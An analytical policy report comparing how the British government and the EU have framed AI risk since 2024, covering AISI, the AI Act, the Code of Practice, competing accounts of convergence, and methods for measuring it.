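# British and EU Framing of AI Risk Since 2024

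## British and EU accounts of AI risk up to mid-2024

The British government and the European Union both wrote general policies on artificial intelligence in the early 2020s, but they described its risks differently. By mid-2024, British ministers talked most about the risk that the most capable AI models could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, automate cyberattacks, or escape human control. The EU had just passed the AI Act, which treats AI mainly as a product that companies sell in the single market and that can harm people's health, safety or rights. In July 2024, the Labour Party won the British general election and replaced the Conservative government that had developed the British position.

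Identifying changes since mid-2024 requires a fixed description of where each side started. "Account of risk" is a loose phrase, but scholars of political communication have a more precise term, the frame. In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A full frame defines a problem, names a cause, passes a moral judgement and proposes a remedy. Entman's example is the cold-war frame in American news, which treated civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the judgement, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

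The same facts can be framed in different ways. Entman retells an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. Seventy-two percent chose to save 200 for certain rather than take a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When the experimenters described the same choice in terms of deaths (400 for certain, or a two-in-three chance of 600), only 22 percent chose the certain option.

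Entman also thought that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes, and he criticised researchers who count every positive or negative phrase as if each had equal weight. That warning applies well to government papers on AI, which are long and mention nearly every risk somewhere. A risk mentioned once in a box on page 50 is usually not part of the frame, though Entman allowed that even a lone mention can strike a reader who already thinks that way. The better evidence of a government's frame is which risks it puts at the centre and which it proposes remedies for.

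### Britain: from sector rules to the frontier

British AI policy initially focused on the risks of particular uses rather than on catastrophe. In March 2023, the UK government's consultation white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, asked existing regulators to apply five principles within their own fields: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The principles had no statutory force, and ministers ruled out a new AI regulator. They wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, since a chatbot that summarises an article poses quite different risks from one that gives medical advice.

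The white paper mostly describes everyday harms, such as deepfake pornography, a credit-scoring tool that offers worse terms by race or gender, and home devices that record private conversations. Existential risk appears in a box about a proposed central risk unit, as an example of a high-impact, low-probability risk. Ministers worried at least as much about regulation itself. They wrote that "rigid and onerous" legal duties could hold back innovation and that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk. Little in the white paper suggested that Britain would soon become known for warning about catastrophic AI.

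In autumn 2023 the British government's emphasis shifted to frontier AI, its term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of these models in October, and hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most significant capabilities of frontier models, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern.

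The Declaration's early paragraphs cover housing, employment, justice, human rights, bias and privacy, all of which the signatories call critically important. It then turns to frontier AI, and its agenda for joint action covers only frontier risk. The rights language seems sincere, but the Declaration attaches no programme of work to it. In Entman's terms, it is present in the text but not very salient.

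On the second day of the summit, the government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) to carry out the new programme of work. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that ministers had announced in April. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023) gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. AISI would test models for their usefulness to criminals and weapon-makers, their effects on society, the strength of their safeguards, and abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or copying themselves. According to the paper, the problem arose because developers' ability to build powerful systems had outpaced anyone's ability to make them safe. The paper also argues that the state should do the testing because evaluations that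 touch on national security need very sensitive knowledge that only governments have.

Government funding also favoured the Taskforce and AISI over the sector regulators, which were supposed to deal with bias, privacy and other issues. The Taskforce started with £100 million, and ministers promised AISI the Taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year to the end of the decade, if it could show a continuing need. They gave the regulators £10 million between them. The comparison is rough because the Taskforce had other jobs, including finding uses for AI in public services.

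*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the UK government's February response to the consultation on its white paper, was the last full statement of the Conservative position. It grouped AI risks into societal harms, misuse and autonomy, without ranking them. Ministers had changed their position on legislation. They now expected that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, and they made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that develop highly capable general-purpose systems. They argued that a medicines or finance regulator can police a particular use of AI, but that hundreds of uses depend on a general-purpose model. A single flaw can therefore cause harm across the whole economy, and no regulator clearly has the job of preventing it. The developer may be the only party able to fix the flaw, but existing law often does not cover the developer.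 Ministers set no date for legislation, saying they would legislate once they were confident it was right and rely on voluntary commitments until then.

### The EU: a product law with rights in it

The EU set out its position in a statute, the AI Act. The European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 21 May. It entered into force on 1 August. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the EU chose binding rules, while regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations. Legislators have since changed parts of the Act through the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so this report uses the 2024 text as its baseline.

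The opening recitals of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) state two purposes. The first is to let AI goods and services move freely within the single market. Some member states had begun to consider their own AI rules, and legislators wanted one set of rules because differing national rules would break up that market. The second is to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, meaning the rights in the EU Charter, such as privacy, equality and free expression. Legislators attributed harm to the particular application and use of AI and to its level of technical development. Their moral standard was that AI should be "human-centric", a tool that serves people and increases their well-being.

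The remedy follows the pattern of EU product law, and the burden rises with the risk of the use:

- The Act bans a short list of practices outright, among them social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases.
- High-risk systems include AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, border control and the courts. Providers must manage risks, check their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show conformity before they sell.
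- Some other systems carry transparency duties. A chatbot's provider, for instance, must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine.
- Everything else stays largely free of new obligations.

General-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products, do not fit this scheme because their risk depends on how people later use them. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on them, but the final Act has one. All providers of such models must document them and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Providers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to models of that class. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

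The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as the European Commission explains in *Scope and objectives*. By contrast, national security was close to the centre of the British case for AISI.

### What AISI and the AI Office may do

AISI is a research body inside government. Ministers created it without an Act of Parliament, and their founding paper states that it is not a regulator. It cannot make a company hand over a model. At first, its access depended on a pledge that leading AI companies had made to the Taskforce. It does not certify models as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release them, and its evaluations have no pass mark. If a developer refused to cooperate, AISI could do little more than tell ministers.

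The EU's counterpart, the AI Office, is part of the European Commission, which set it up in early 2024. National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but the Commission alone enforces the chapter on general-purpose models, through the AI Office. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission may demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself (with access to the source code if necessary), and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

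In mid-2024, though, the AI Office could not yet use these legal powers. The duties on model providers were to start in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later. AISI was already testing models, although it had no legal powers.

### The baseline in mid-2024

Put into Entman's four parts, with a row for the concerns that each side held less prominently, the two positions looked like this:

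| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Misuse or loss of control of frontier AI could do catastrophic harm; slow adoption would waste the benefits | AI can harm health, safety and fundamental rights; differing national rules would split the market |
| Cause | Capabilities grow faster than anyone's understanding of them | Particular uses of AI; for general-purpose models, their capability and reach |
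| Moral judgement | Frontier developers carry a special responsibility; legislating too early also does harm | AI must serve people and respect Charter rights; some uses are unacceptable |
| Remedy | State testing and research, voluntary commitments, existing regulators; binding rules at some later date | Bans, duties before sale, fines; extra duties for the most capable models |
| Less prominent | Bias, discrimination, privacy, jobs | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |

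Britain and the EU already shared some of each other's concerns. AISI's first list of testing priorities included privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. When British ministers argued in February 2024 for binding rules on frontier developers, their case study was about biased hiring. A fictional accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that rejects a well-qualified applicant because the underlying model had learned from biased employment data. Under British equality law, it would be hard to hold anyone but the firm liable. The Commission also uses a CV-screening tool to explain the AI Act, under which both the tool's developer and the bank that uses it have duties. Both sides had identified the same harm and the same gap in the law, but the EU had legislated to fill the gap while Britain was still considering who should be responsible.

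The EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, including its warning of catastrophic harm. The declaration also refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". EU legislators later used the same words in Recital 110 of the AI Act, which also lists chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and harmful bias.

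## Four answers to whether the two accounts are converging

By mid-2024 Britain and the EU had agreed to some of the same sentences about catastrophic harm while building very different institutions. There are four main answers to whether their accounts have moved closer since then: they are converging, the old difference persists, the two sides agree on the risks but not on the remedy, or both have moved towards growth and security instead of towards each other. Most officials, scholars and campaigners write about London or Brussels, not both, so some of the positions below combine claims that different people made about each side.

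### Convergence on the same severe risks

The case for convergence starts with the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code's safety chapter names four "specified" risks that every company signing it has to examine: harmful manipulation, CBRN threats (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear), cyber offence and loss of control (CSET, 2025).

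Three of the four risks were already British priorities. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee to explain AISI's new name. He said AISI would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). Near the end of the letter he added that risks might also come "from the models themselves" if people were not directing them, which describes loss of control.

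The argument has four premises:

- The risks that a text puts first are a better guide to its frame than everything else it mentions.
- Both sides mean roughly the same thing by "loss of control" or "cyber offence".
- The Code speaks for the EU, and AISI's remit speaks for Britain.
- The overlap has grown since mid-2024. Otherwise it is an old agreement and not convergence.

Nobody seems to have defended this position for both governments, so it is best treated as a reading of the documents. The EU half has supporters. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos, who commented on drafts of the Code, welcomed its list of four default risks, partly because no company's own safety framework covered all of them at the time. interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) places the Code in the same line of development as the Bletchley summit and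 the national safety institutes.

Some of the best evidence for convergence comes from critics of the third draft of the Code. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) complained that the draft had made assessing risks to human rights optional and had moved discrimination off the compulsory list. They thought this misread the AI Act. If their description is accurate, the EU's guidance for the most capable models had moved closer to the British order of priorities. The final version partly reversed this change. According to CSET, companies must also identify any other systemic risks their models pose, including risks to fundamental rights.

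The match is also less close than it appears, because Kyle counted child sexual abuse material among the serious risks with security implications, whereas it was on the draft Code's optional list.

### A lasting difference between security and rights

Those who see a lasting difference can accept the shared list and still think it changes little. The EU's four risks appear in a law that also covers hiring, credit scoring and border control. Kyle, by contrast, wrote that AISI "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

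British campaigners objected immediately. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned" that bias had been removed from AISI's scope (The Independent, *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". The academic paper *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the renaming as a loss of access because it left affected people with fewer ways to contest what AISI does.

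All of these critics are talking about Britain. Neil Ross of the consultancy Public First comes closer to holding the position for both sides. In his technology chapter for *UK-EU Alignment and Divergence* by Barnard, Dayan and colleagues (2026), he says that Brussels may have overregulated AI but has "certainly built in greater protections for its citizens". He thinks British governments have mostly failed to give their technology policy a social rationale and have relied on arguments that appeal to business. His contrast is between protection and commerce, so it supports the claim about the EU better than the claim that Britain thinks in terms of security.

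The position assumes that AISI's remit represents British policy as a whole, that the EU's language of rights has practical effects, and that these differences matter more than the shared list. The first assumption is doubtful. Kyle said that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through a funding scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance. The Code's drafters gave a similar reason for demoting rights. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* reports their argument that a model's developer cannot foresee every use, and that the companies building applications on it should answer for those that infringe rights. Both sides gave bias a smaller place in the testing of frontier models and said that it should mainly be handled elsewhere.

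Some academics also dispute the assumption about rights. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025), which compares the EU with the United States, argues that EU rules on AI are "less about enshrining rights than about managing risk" and keeping society stable. If so, the British and EU approaches differ more in vocabulary than in purpose.

### The same risks, but different remedies

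More named people give the third answer than any other. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, call Britain "less cautious than the EU but more willing to address risks than the US". They say that Britain responded to worries about the most capable models but, unlike the EU, did not regulate their development.

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result by comparing AISI and the AI Office function by function. The two bodies overlap in monitoring risks and evaluating models, but not in enforcement.

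British MPs made the same point about their own country in November 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and halt their deployment. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes what can happen without such powers. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days.

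Ministers have defended the lack of a law, at least for now. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. By December the government was putting an international agreement ahead of domestic legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It hoped to secure the agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

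This answer holds only if the two sides share the convergence camp's list of risks, the difference in legal force is real, and that difference is more than a delay. The second condition is the safest. The Code is voluntary, but Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that a company that refuses to sign is still bound by the AI Act and must show compliance some other way. A company that refuses to work with AISI faces no comparable duty.

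It is much less clear whether the difference will last. Ritchie and colleagues note that the government elected in 2024 had promised to fill the gap in British law. If ministers legislate after a G20 agreement, much of the disagreement over remedies will have been about timing.

### Movement towards growth and security

The fourth answer starts from changes on both sides. Csernatoni (2025) writes in *The EU's AI Power Play* that the EU has taken a "deregulatory turn" and presents it as necessary to keep up with American and Chinese companies. In the Press Council of South Africa's *EU's pivot to 'competitive' industrial policy risks rights-based tech*, Kai Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, says that policymaking focused on fundamental rights "was replaced by a strong focus now on competitiveness". In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk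 duties, a proposal that Fattahi (2025), in *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot*, attributed to pressure from the United States and competition from China.

On the British side, Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, read AISI's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. Others saw a general trend. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), written during the Paris summit that February, says that since Bletchley policymakers had shifted their focus from long-term fears about AI to short-term economic gain.

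Put together, these accounts give a position with the following premises:

- Both governments changed their priorities, and did not merely rename old ones.
- Growth and security gained ground at the expense of rights in the EU and of catastrophic risk in Britain.
- The main causes lay outside, in Washington and in competition with American and Chinese companies.
- The changes left the two sides about as far apart as before.

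The claim about causes is hard to establish. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of AI testing, describes AISI's renaming, the replacement of its American counterpart, and the summits' change of theme from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact" as shifts away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. But it says each shift had an independent cause. Mügge and Saari (2025), in *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, ask whether the EU was giving in to President Trump or deliberately building up its own industry. They think the Commission dropped its planned AI Liability Directive, a law to help assign blame for harm from AI, mostly because it could not gather enough support. Mario Draghi's report for the EU, which blamed burdensome rules for weak competitiveness, came out in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

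The fourth answer has a logical problem too. Two governments moving toward the same position will usually get closer to each other, whether or not either intends it. The fourth answer therefore contradicts the first only if the distance between them stayed the same as they moved. Otherwise it explains the convergence. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan for a global AI code, which he announced in autumn 2026 with a promise to be "clear-eyed about its risks", also fits awkwardly with the idea that Britain had lost interest in such dangers.

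### Where the answers part

The convergence and remedy camps look at much the same documents but disagree about what a frame is. Entman defines a frame as having four parts, one of which is the remedy, so a shared list of risks is only partial convergence. But governments can also choose different tools for reasons that have little to do with how they see a danger, so the most useful evidence is the reasons they give. If British ministers put off a law because they want other countries to agree first, they may well see the problem as the EU does, but if they count regulation itself among the harms, as the 2023 white paper did, the disagreement extends to the problem itself. Ross reports an intermediate reason, that industry and government both doubted whether anyone could legislate well for a technology that was changing so fast.

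Another dispute is over which texts represent a government's position. The people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter describe themselves, on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, as "independent AI experts" appointed by the Commission. The AI Act's lead negotiators did not accept the draft as a fair account of the law. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the responsible commissioner, they insisted that systemic risk includes risks to fundamental rights. In Britain, Kyle's letter covers one research body, and the MPs' report does not commit ministers to anything. Formal approval by the Commission or by ministers would be strong evidence of a government's position, as would money, staff and enforcement. The risks that the AI Office pursues with companies will show more about the EU's priorities than a draft can. An argument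 for convergence that fails without the Code supports a conclusion only about the Code.

Which side moved towards the other depends partly on AISI's focus before it was renamed, which is disputed. Kyle told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected priorities that AISI's team had "always focussed on". The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that considered the renaming a missed opportunity, agreed that AISI had always dealt mainly with extreme risks. If they are right, Britain stood still and any movement was by the EU. But The Independent notes that Rishi Sunak, as prime minister, had promised that AISI would also explore "social harms like bias and misinformation".

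Perhaps neither side borrowed from the other. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues trace the AI Act's description of systemic risk in Recital 110 to a code of conduct from the G7, which includes Britain. Dated texts are good evidence on this point, especially AISI's published work before and after February 2025 and the successive drafts of the EU's Code of Practice. The strongest evidence would be a draft that cited AISI's research as the reason for a change.

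Finally, people disagree about whether cooperation shows agreement. The Tony Blair Institute's *Exploring EU-UK Collaboration on AI* (2024) recommended close ties between AISI and the AI Office "while allowing for divergent political priorities", so it assumed that the two could work together without agreeing. Similar wording is weak evidence too. When British and EU financial regulators echoed each other's warnings about frontier models in September 2026, GlobalCapital's *Don't be fooled by rhyming regulators* attributed this to the difficulty of the subject and saw no rapprochement. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a more demanding standard by separating tasks that need little agreement, such as sharing evaluation tools, from those that need more, such as recognising each other's results. They expect that each side may want to set its own thresholds for acceptable risk. A common threshold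 would be good evidence of a common view, and so would the AI Office acting against a company based on an AISI test.

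## How convergence in risk framing can be measured

Political scientists were debating how to measure policy convergence long before governments had AI policies, mostly in work on the environment, welfare and data protection. Knill (2005), in *Cross-national policy convergence*, defines it as any increase over time in the similarity of one or more characteristics of a policy across a set of jurisdictions. Under this definition, agreement at a single date, such as the Bletchley Declaration, is not enough to show convergence. Researchers also have to specify which characteristic they are measuring, because two governments can become more similar in one respect and less similar in another.

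### Which part of policy to compare

Colin Bennett's *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?* (1991) grew out of research on data protection, in which he had found that Europe and the United States reached similar legal remedies by different processes. He separated five things that might converge:

- Goals are the problems that governments want to deal with, such as misuse of frontier models.
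- Content means the formal texts, such as statutes and rules.
- Instruments are the tools for carrying out policy, such as a testing body or a regulator that can impose fines.
- Outcomes are the effects of the policy.
- Style is the way governments make policy, for instance by consensus or through open conflict.

Framing falls mostly under goals, but also partly under instruments, because Entman counts the remedy as part of a frame. Outcomes are of little use for AI so far because the EU's rules on general-purpose models are new. Even for older fields, *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) sets outcomes aside because many other things affect them.

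A government can also change how it talks without changing what it does. *Clarifying Convergence* (Pollitt, 2001) examines public administration reforms, which politicians liked to describe as a worldwide movement. It distinguishes convergence in talk, decisions, working practice and results, and finds that one often fails to lead to the next. Britain adopted a national citizen's charter in 1991, France in 1992 and Italy in 1993, but in 1998 most Italians could not remember hearing of theirs. Practice can also converge while talk diverges, as when field agencies finally master a common practice just as their political leaders move on to a new reform. AISI and the AI Office could in principle run the same tests while ministers and commissioners describe the dangers quite differently.

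Measured convergence also depends on the level of detail being compared. In *Theoretical framework*, a later book chapter, Holzinger and Knill expect governments to converge most on having some policy about a problem, less on the instruments, and least on the settings, such as the exact level of an emissions limit. By that reasoning, it is not very surprising that the UK and the EU both have a policy on frontier models, but it would be more surprising if they used the same cutoff for which models count as frontier.

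Examining policies in more detail can reverse a finding of convergence. In *Sport policy convergence*, Houlihan imagines three countries that halve the gap in their spending per head on youth sport over ten years. Over the same period, their funding sources diverge. All three start by using the education budget, but by the end one uses the welfare budget, another uses the sports ministry's, and the third still uses education. Houlihan thinks the level of detail should depend largely on the research question. For risk framing, that means looking at how each government names, explains and ranks the dangers, and at what it proposes to do about them.

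### Sigma, beta, gamma and delta

Convergence has four common definitions, each named with a Greek letter. Researchers developed them to compare many countries, and some don't make sense with only two. Suppose a researcher scores Britain and the EU from 0 to 10 on how much weight each gives to catastrophic risk.

Sigma-convergence is a fall in the spread of the scores, usually measured by their standard deviation. With two cases, the standard deviation is half the distance between them. If Britain scores 8 and the EU scores 2, the standard deviation is 3. If the EU then rises to 5, the standard deviation falls to 1.5. Sigma-convergence therefore works well for a pair, where it means that the gap has narrowed.

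Beta-convergence means that laggards catch up with leaders. With thirty countries, a researcher can check whether those that started lowest rose fastest, but with two, the researcher can only see who moved and how far. That is worth recording, but it can mislead. If Britain's score stays at 6 while the EU's rises from 4 to 10, the EU has more than caught up, yet the gap has doubled from 2 to 4. It is also hard to say who the laggard is when the subject is which risks a government worries about.

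Gamma-convergence measures changes in ranking, so it has no real use for comparing only two countries. They can only swap places or stay as they are, and the gap between them could shrink from six points to almost nothing without changing the ranking.

Delta-convergence measures each side's distance from a chosen model. The list of risks in the International AI Safety Report could serve as that model. According to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), 100 experts worked on the report, with an advisory panel from thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Britain commissioned the report after the Bletchley summit, so it is not a perfectly neutral benchmark.

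Two governments can move towards the same policy model without getting closer to each other. If Britain goes from 4 to 7 on a scale of concern for economic growth, and the EU goes from 1 to 4, both are nearer to 10 but the gap between them is still 3. Holzinger and Knill class this as movement in the same direction, with neither convergence nor divergence. The view that Britain and the EU have both turned towards growth and security, but are no closer to each other, is a claim of this kind.

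### Coding documents by hand

All of these measures need numbers, but policy papers are prose. Traditionally, people read every document and record which categories appear, using a codebook that defines each category.

In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) measured convergence across 74 national and 3 regional AI strategies from 2017 to 2025. They read the strategies once to list goals, approaches and principles, and again to code each strategy against that list. They copied out the passage supporting each code, then converted the results to 1 (present) or 0 (absent). Support for national AI research appeared in 71 of the 74 national strategies and ethical use of AI in 68, but only 23 had human rights as a goal and 15 had national security. Faveri and Bhasin call this pattern "divergence-within-convergence", meaning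 that governments adopt the same high-level language but commit to different things.

In the study's European results, member states mentioned human rights and national security as goals more often than the Commission did, which does not fit the usual picture of Brussels as the guardian of rights. The choice of document may explain this. The EU strategy in the study is the Commission's 2025 AI Continent Action Plan, an economic programme, while the rights language is mostly in the AI Act, which is a law and not a strategy.

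The study has other limits. Its European comparison is between the Commission and member states, so it leaves out Britain, and the study excludes 11 strategies that were not in English. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge that the yearly totals also depend on how many strategies governments published, from 3 in 2017 to 18 in 2019. A strategy also scores 1 whether it gives national security a sentence or a chapter.

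A graded scale deals with part of that last problem. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses data from an MIT project that scored more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents from 1 to 3 on each of 24 kinds of risk. A risk the document never mentions gets a 1, and good coverage requires clear and specific references over several sentences. Such a scale could distinguish Britain's 2023 white paper, which has a boxed aside about existential risk, from a document mainly about that risk.

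Two people will often code the same passage differently. The usual check is Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders look for "loss of control" in 20 passages. Both find it in one passage, neither finds it in 17, and they differ over the other two. They agree 90 percent of the time, so their observed disagreement is 2/20, or 0.10. Of their 40 judgements, 4 are "present" and 36 are "absent", so two judgements drawn at random would differ with a probability of (2 × 4 × 36) ÷ (40 × 39), or about 0.185. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.185, or about 0.46. Krippendorff's rule of thumb was to rely on codes that reach 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80,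 so this code would be too unreliable even for tentative conclusions.

The agreement figure is low because the code is rare, and coders can agree most of the time just by marking everything absent. This matters for AI policy papers, where loss of control may get two sentences in forty pages. Faveri and Bhasin's methods section gives no agreement figure, so it is hard to know how closely another team would reproduce their counts.

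*Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) suggests that the problem is common. Groups of three annotators checked statements about the risks, mitigations and benefits of various uses of AI. They found 93 percent of the risk statements correct, but their intraclass correlation, a related measure of agreement, was only 25 percent. Rarity may again be part of the reason, since so few statements were incorrect.

A high alpha does not show that the codes are right. Two coders with the same training can both code "security" in a paper as national security when the word there refers to protecting a model from theft.

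### Comparing texts by computer

Software can process far more text than a team of human coders, and it applies the same procedure each time. The simplest programs count words, giving extra weight to those that are common in one document and rare in the others. Topic models group passages that use similar language. Embedding models turn each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and a program then calculates how close two lists are.

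*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) applied all three methods to 91 policies, most of them about AI. It split the texts into 1,854 overlapping passages and compared each with definitions of 31 policy features, such as export controls or incident reporting, grouped into five areas. A policy's score on a feature came from the passage closest to that feature's definition. For 73 of the 91 policies, the highest-scoring area was the one the researchers had assigned. Similar patterns appeared in another 883 documents.

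The EU AI Act scored 61 out of 100 on safety and security and 53 on national security. The AI provisions of an American defence act scored 60 on national security. Most scores fell between 40 and 65, so the seven-point gap between the two laws is bigger than it looks, but 53 is still strangely high for a law that does not apply to AI used exclusively for national security. Carvão and colleagues attribute the overlap between safety and national security largely to cybersecurity, which belongs to both areas. They also warn that their scores show whether a topic is present, not whether a provision promotes, restricts or exempts it. A clause that exempts national security from a law could therefore raise the law's national security score.

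The choice of program also affects the scores. Carvão and colleagues gave the same scoring task to six commercial language models. Their own method scored the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, at 50 for antitrust and 39 for industrial policy. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 both scored it at 100 for antitrust, and at 2.5 and 0 respectively for industrial policy. A researcher who scored the 2023 documents with one program and the 2026 documents with another could easily mistake a difference between the programs for a large change in framing.

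Other computational studies cover the EU but not Britain. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) applies topic modelling to EU texts, and the earlier work it reviews includes a comparison of China, the EU and the United States. *When Politicians Talk AI* covers parliamentary debates in the United States, Singapore, the EU and Switzerland. None of these studies was designed to measure how far apart British and EU framing of AI risk was before and after mid-2024.

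### A worked example

The Jaccard index measures how similar two lists are. It divides the number of items that appear in both lists by the number of distinct items across the two, so it runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The documents and codes below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Britain, before 2024 | EU, before 2024 | Britain, after 2024 | EU, after 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
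| Risks | weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, bias | cyberattack, bias, privacy, manipulation, unsafe products | weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, fraud | weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation, bias, privacy |
| Remedies | tests by consent, voluntary pledges, technical standards | bans, checks before sale, technical standards | tests by consent, voluntary pledges, research funding | bans, checks before sale, fines, incident reports, compulsory tests |

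The British and EU lists in the earlier documents contain seven different risks between them. Two of these, cyberattack and bias, are on both lists, so the overlap is 2/7, or 0.29. The later lists also contain seven between them, but three are on both, so the overlap rises to 3/7, or 0.43. The two sides have therefore converged, at least in which risks they list.

The same lists show how each side moved. Comparing the later EU list with the earlier British one gives 4/6, or 0.67, while comparing the later British list with the earlier EU one gives 1/8, or 0.13. So the EU's changes brought the two sides together, and Britain's changes, dropping bias and adding fraud, pushed them apart, which the headline figure of 0.43 does not show.

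Counting remedies as part of the frame reverses the result, giving a slight divergence. The earlier documents share one of five remedies, which makes the combined overlap 3/12, or 0.25. The later ones share none of eight, and the combined overlap falls to 3/15, or 0.20.

That conclusion depends on how the codebook divides its categories, though. If a single category for "model testing" covered both voluntary and compulsory tests, the later documents would share four items out of fourteen, or 0.29. The combined overlap would then have risen since the earlier date, and the result would be convergence instead of divergence. The choice of category matters because whether a company can refuse a test is one of the main things people disagree about when they compare the British and EU approaches. A careful study would publish the result under both codebooks.

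The index also gives every item equal weight, which is the kind of counting that Entman objected to, and it penalises long documents. If a British paper lists three risks, and an EU law lists the same three and nine others, the overlap is only 0.25. Dividing the number of shared risks by the length of the shorter list instead gives 1, so it helps to report both figures.

### Where comparisons go wrong

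It is better to compare similar kinds of text, such as a minister's speech and a commissioner's, or AISI's published priorities and the Code, than to make the more obvious comparison between the AI Act and a British policy paper. A statute has to spell out duties and penalties, while a policy paper can discuss worries at length without doing anything about them. Speeches are harder still to use, because a minister may choose one risk to suit one audience. Pollitt complains that it is easy to pick a few quotations at random and build a grand interpretation on them. Where no good match exists, using the same two kinds of text at both dates at least keeps the mismatch constant.

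The starting date may matter even more. The British emphasis moved from everyday harms to catastrophe between March and November 2023. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) links this shift to a sense of crisis after the release of new generative models, and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. A study that begins in November 2023, close to a peak of alarm, might well find Britain drifting back towards the EU simply because the alarm had faded, while one that begins in March 2023 might find the two sides moving apart and then together again. July 2024 is a reasonable baseline because it marks a change of government and was not chosen to suit a result, but it comes only eight months after Bletchley. Coding documents from several dates would help to show whether there is a trend at all.

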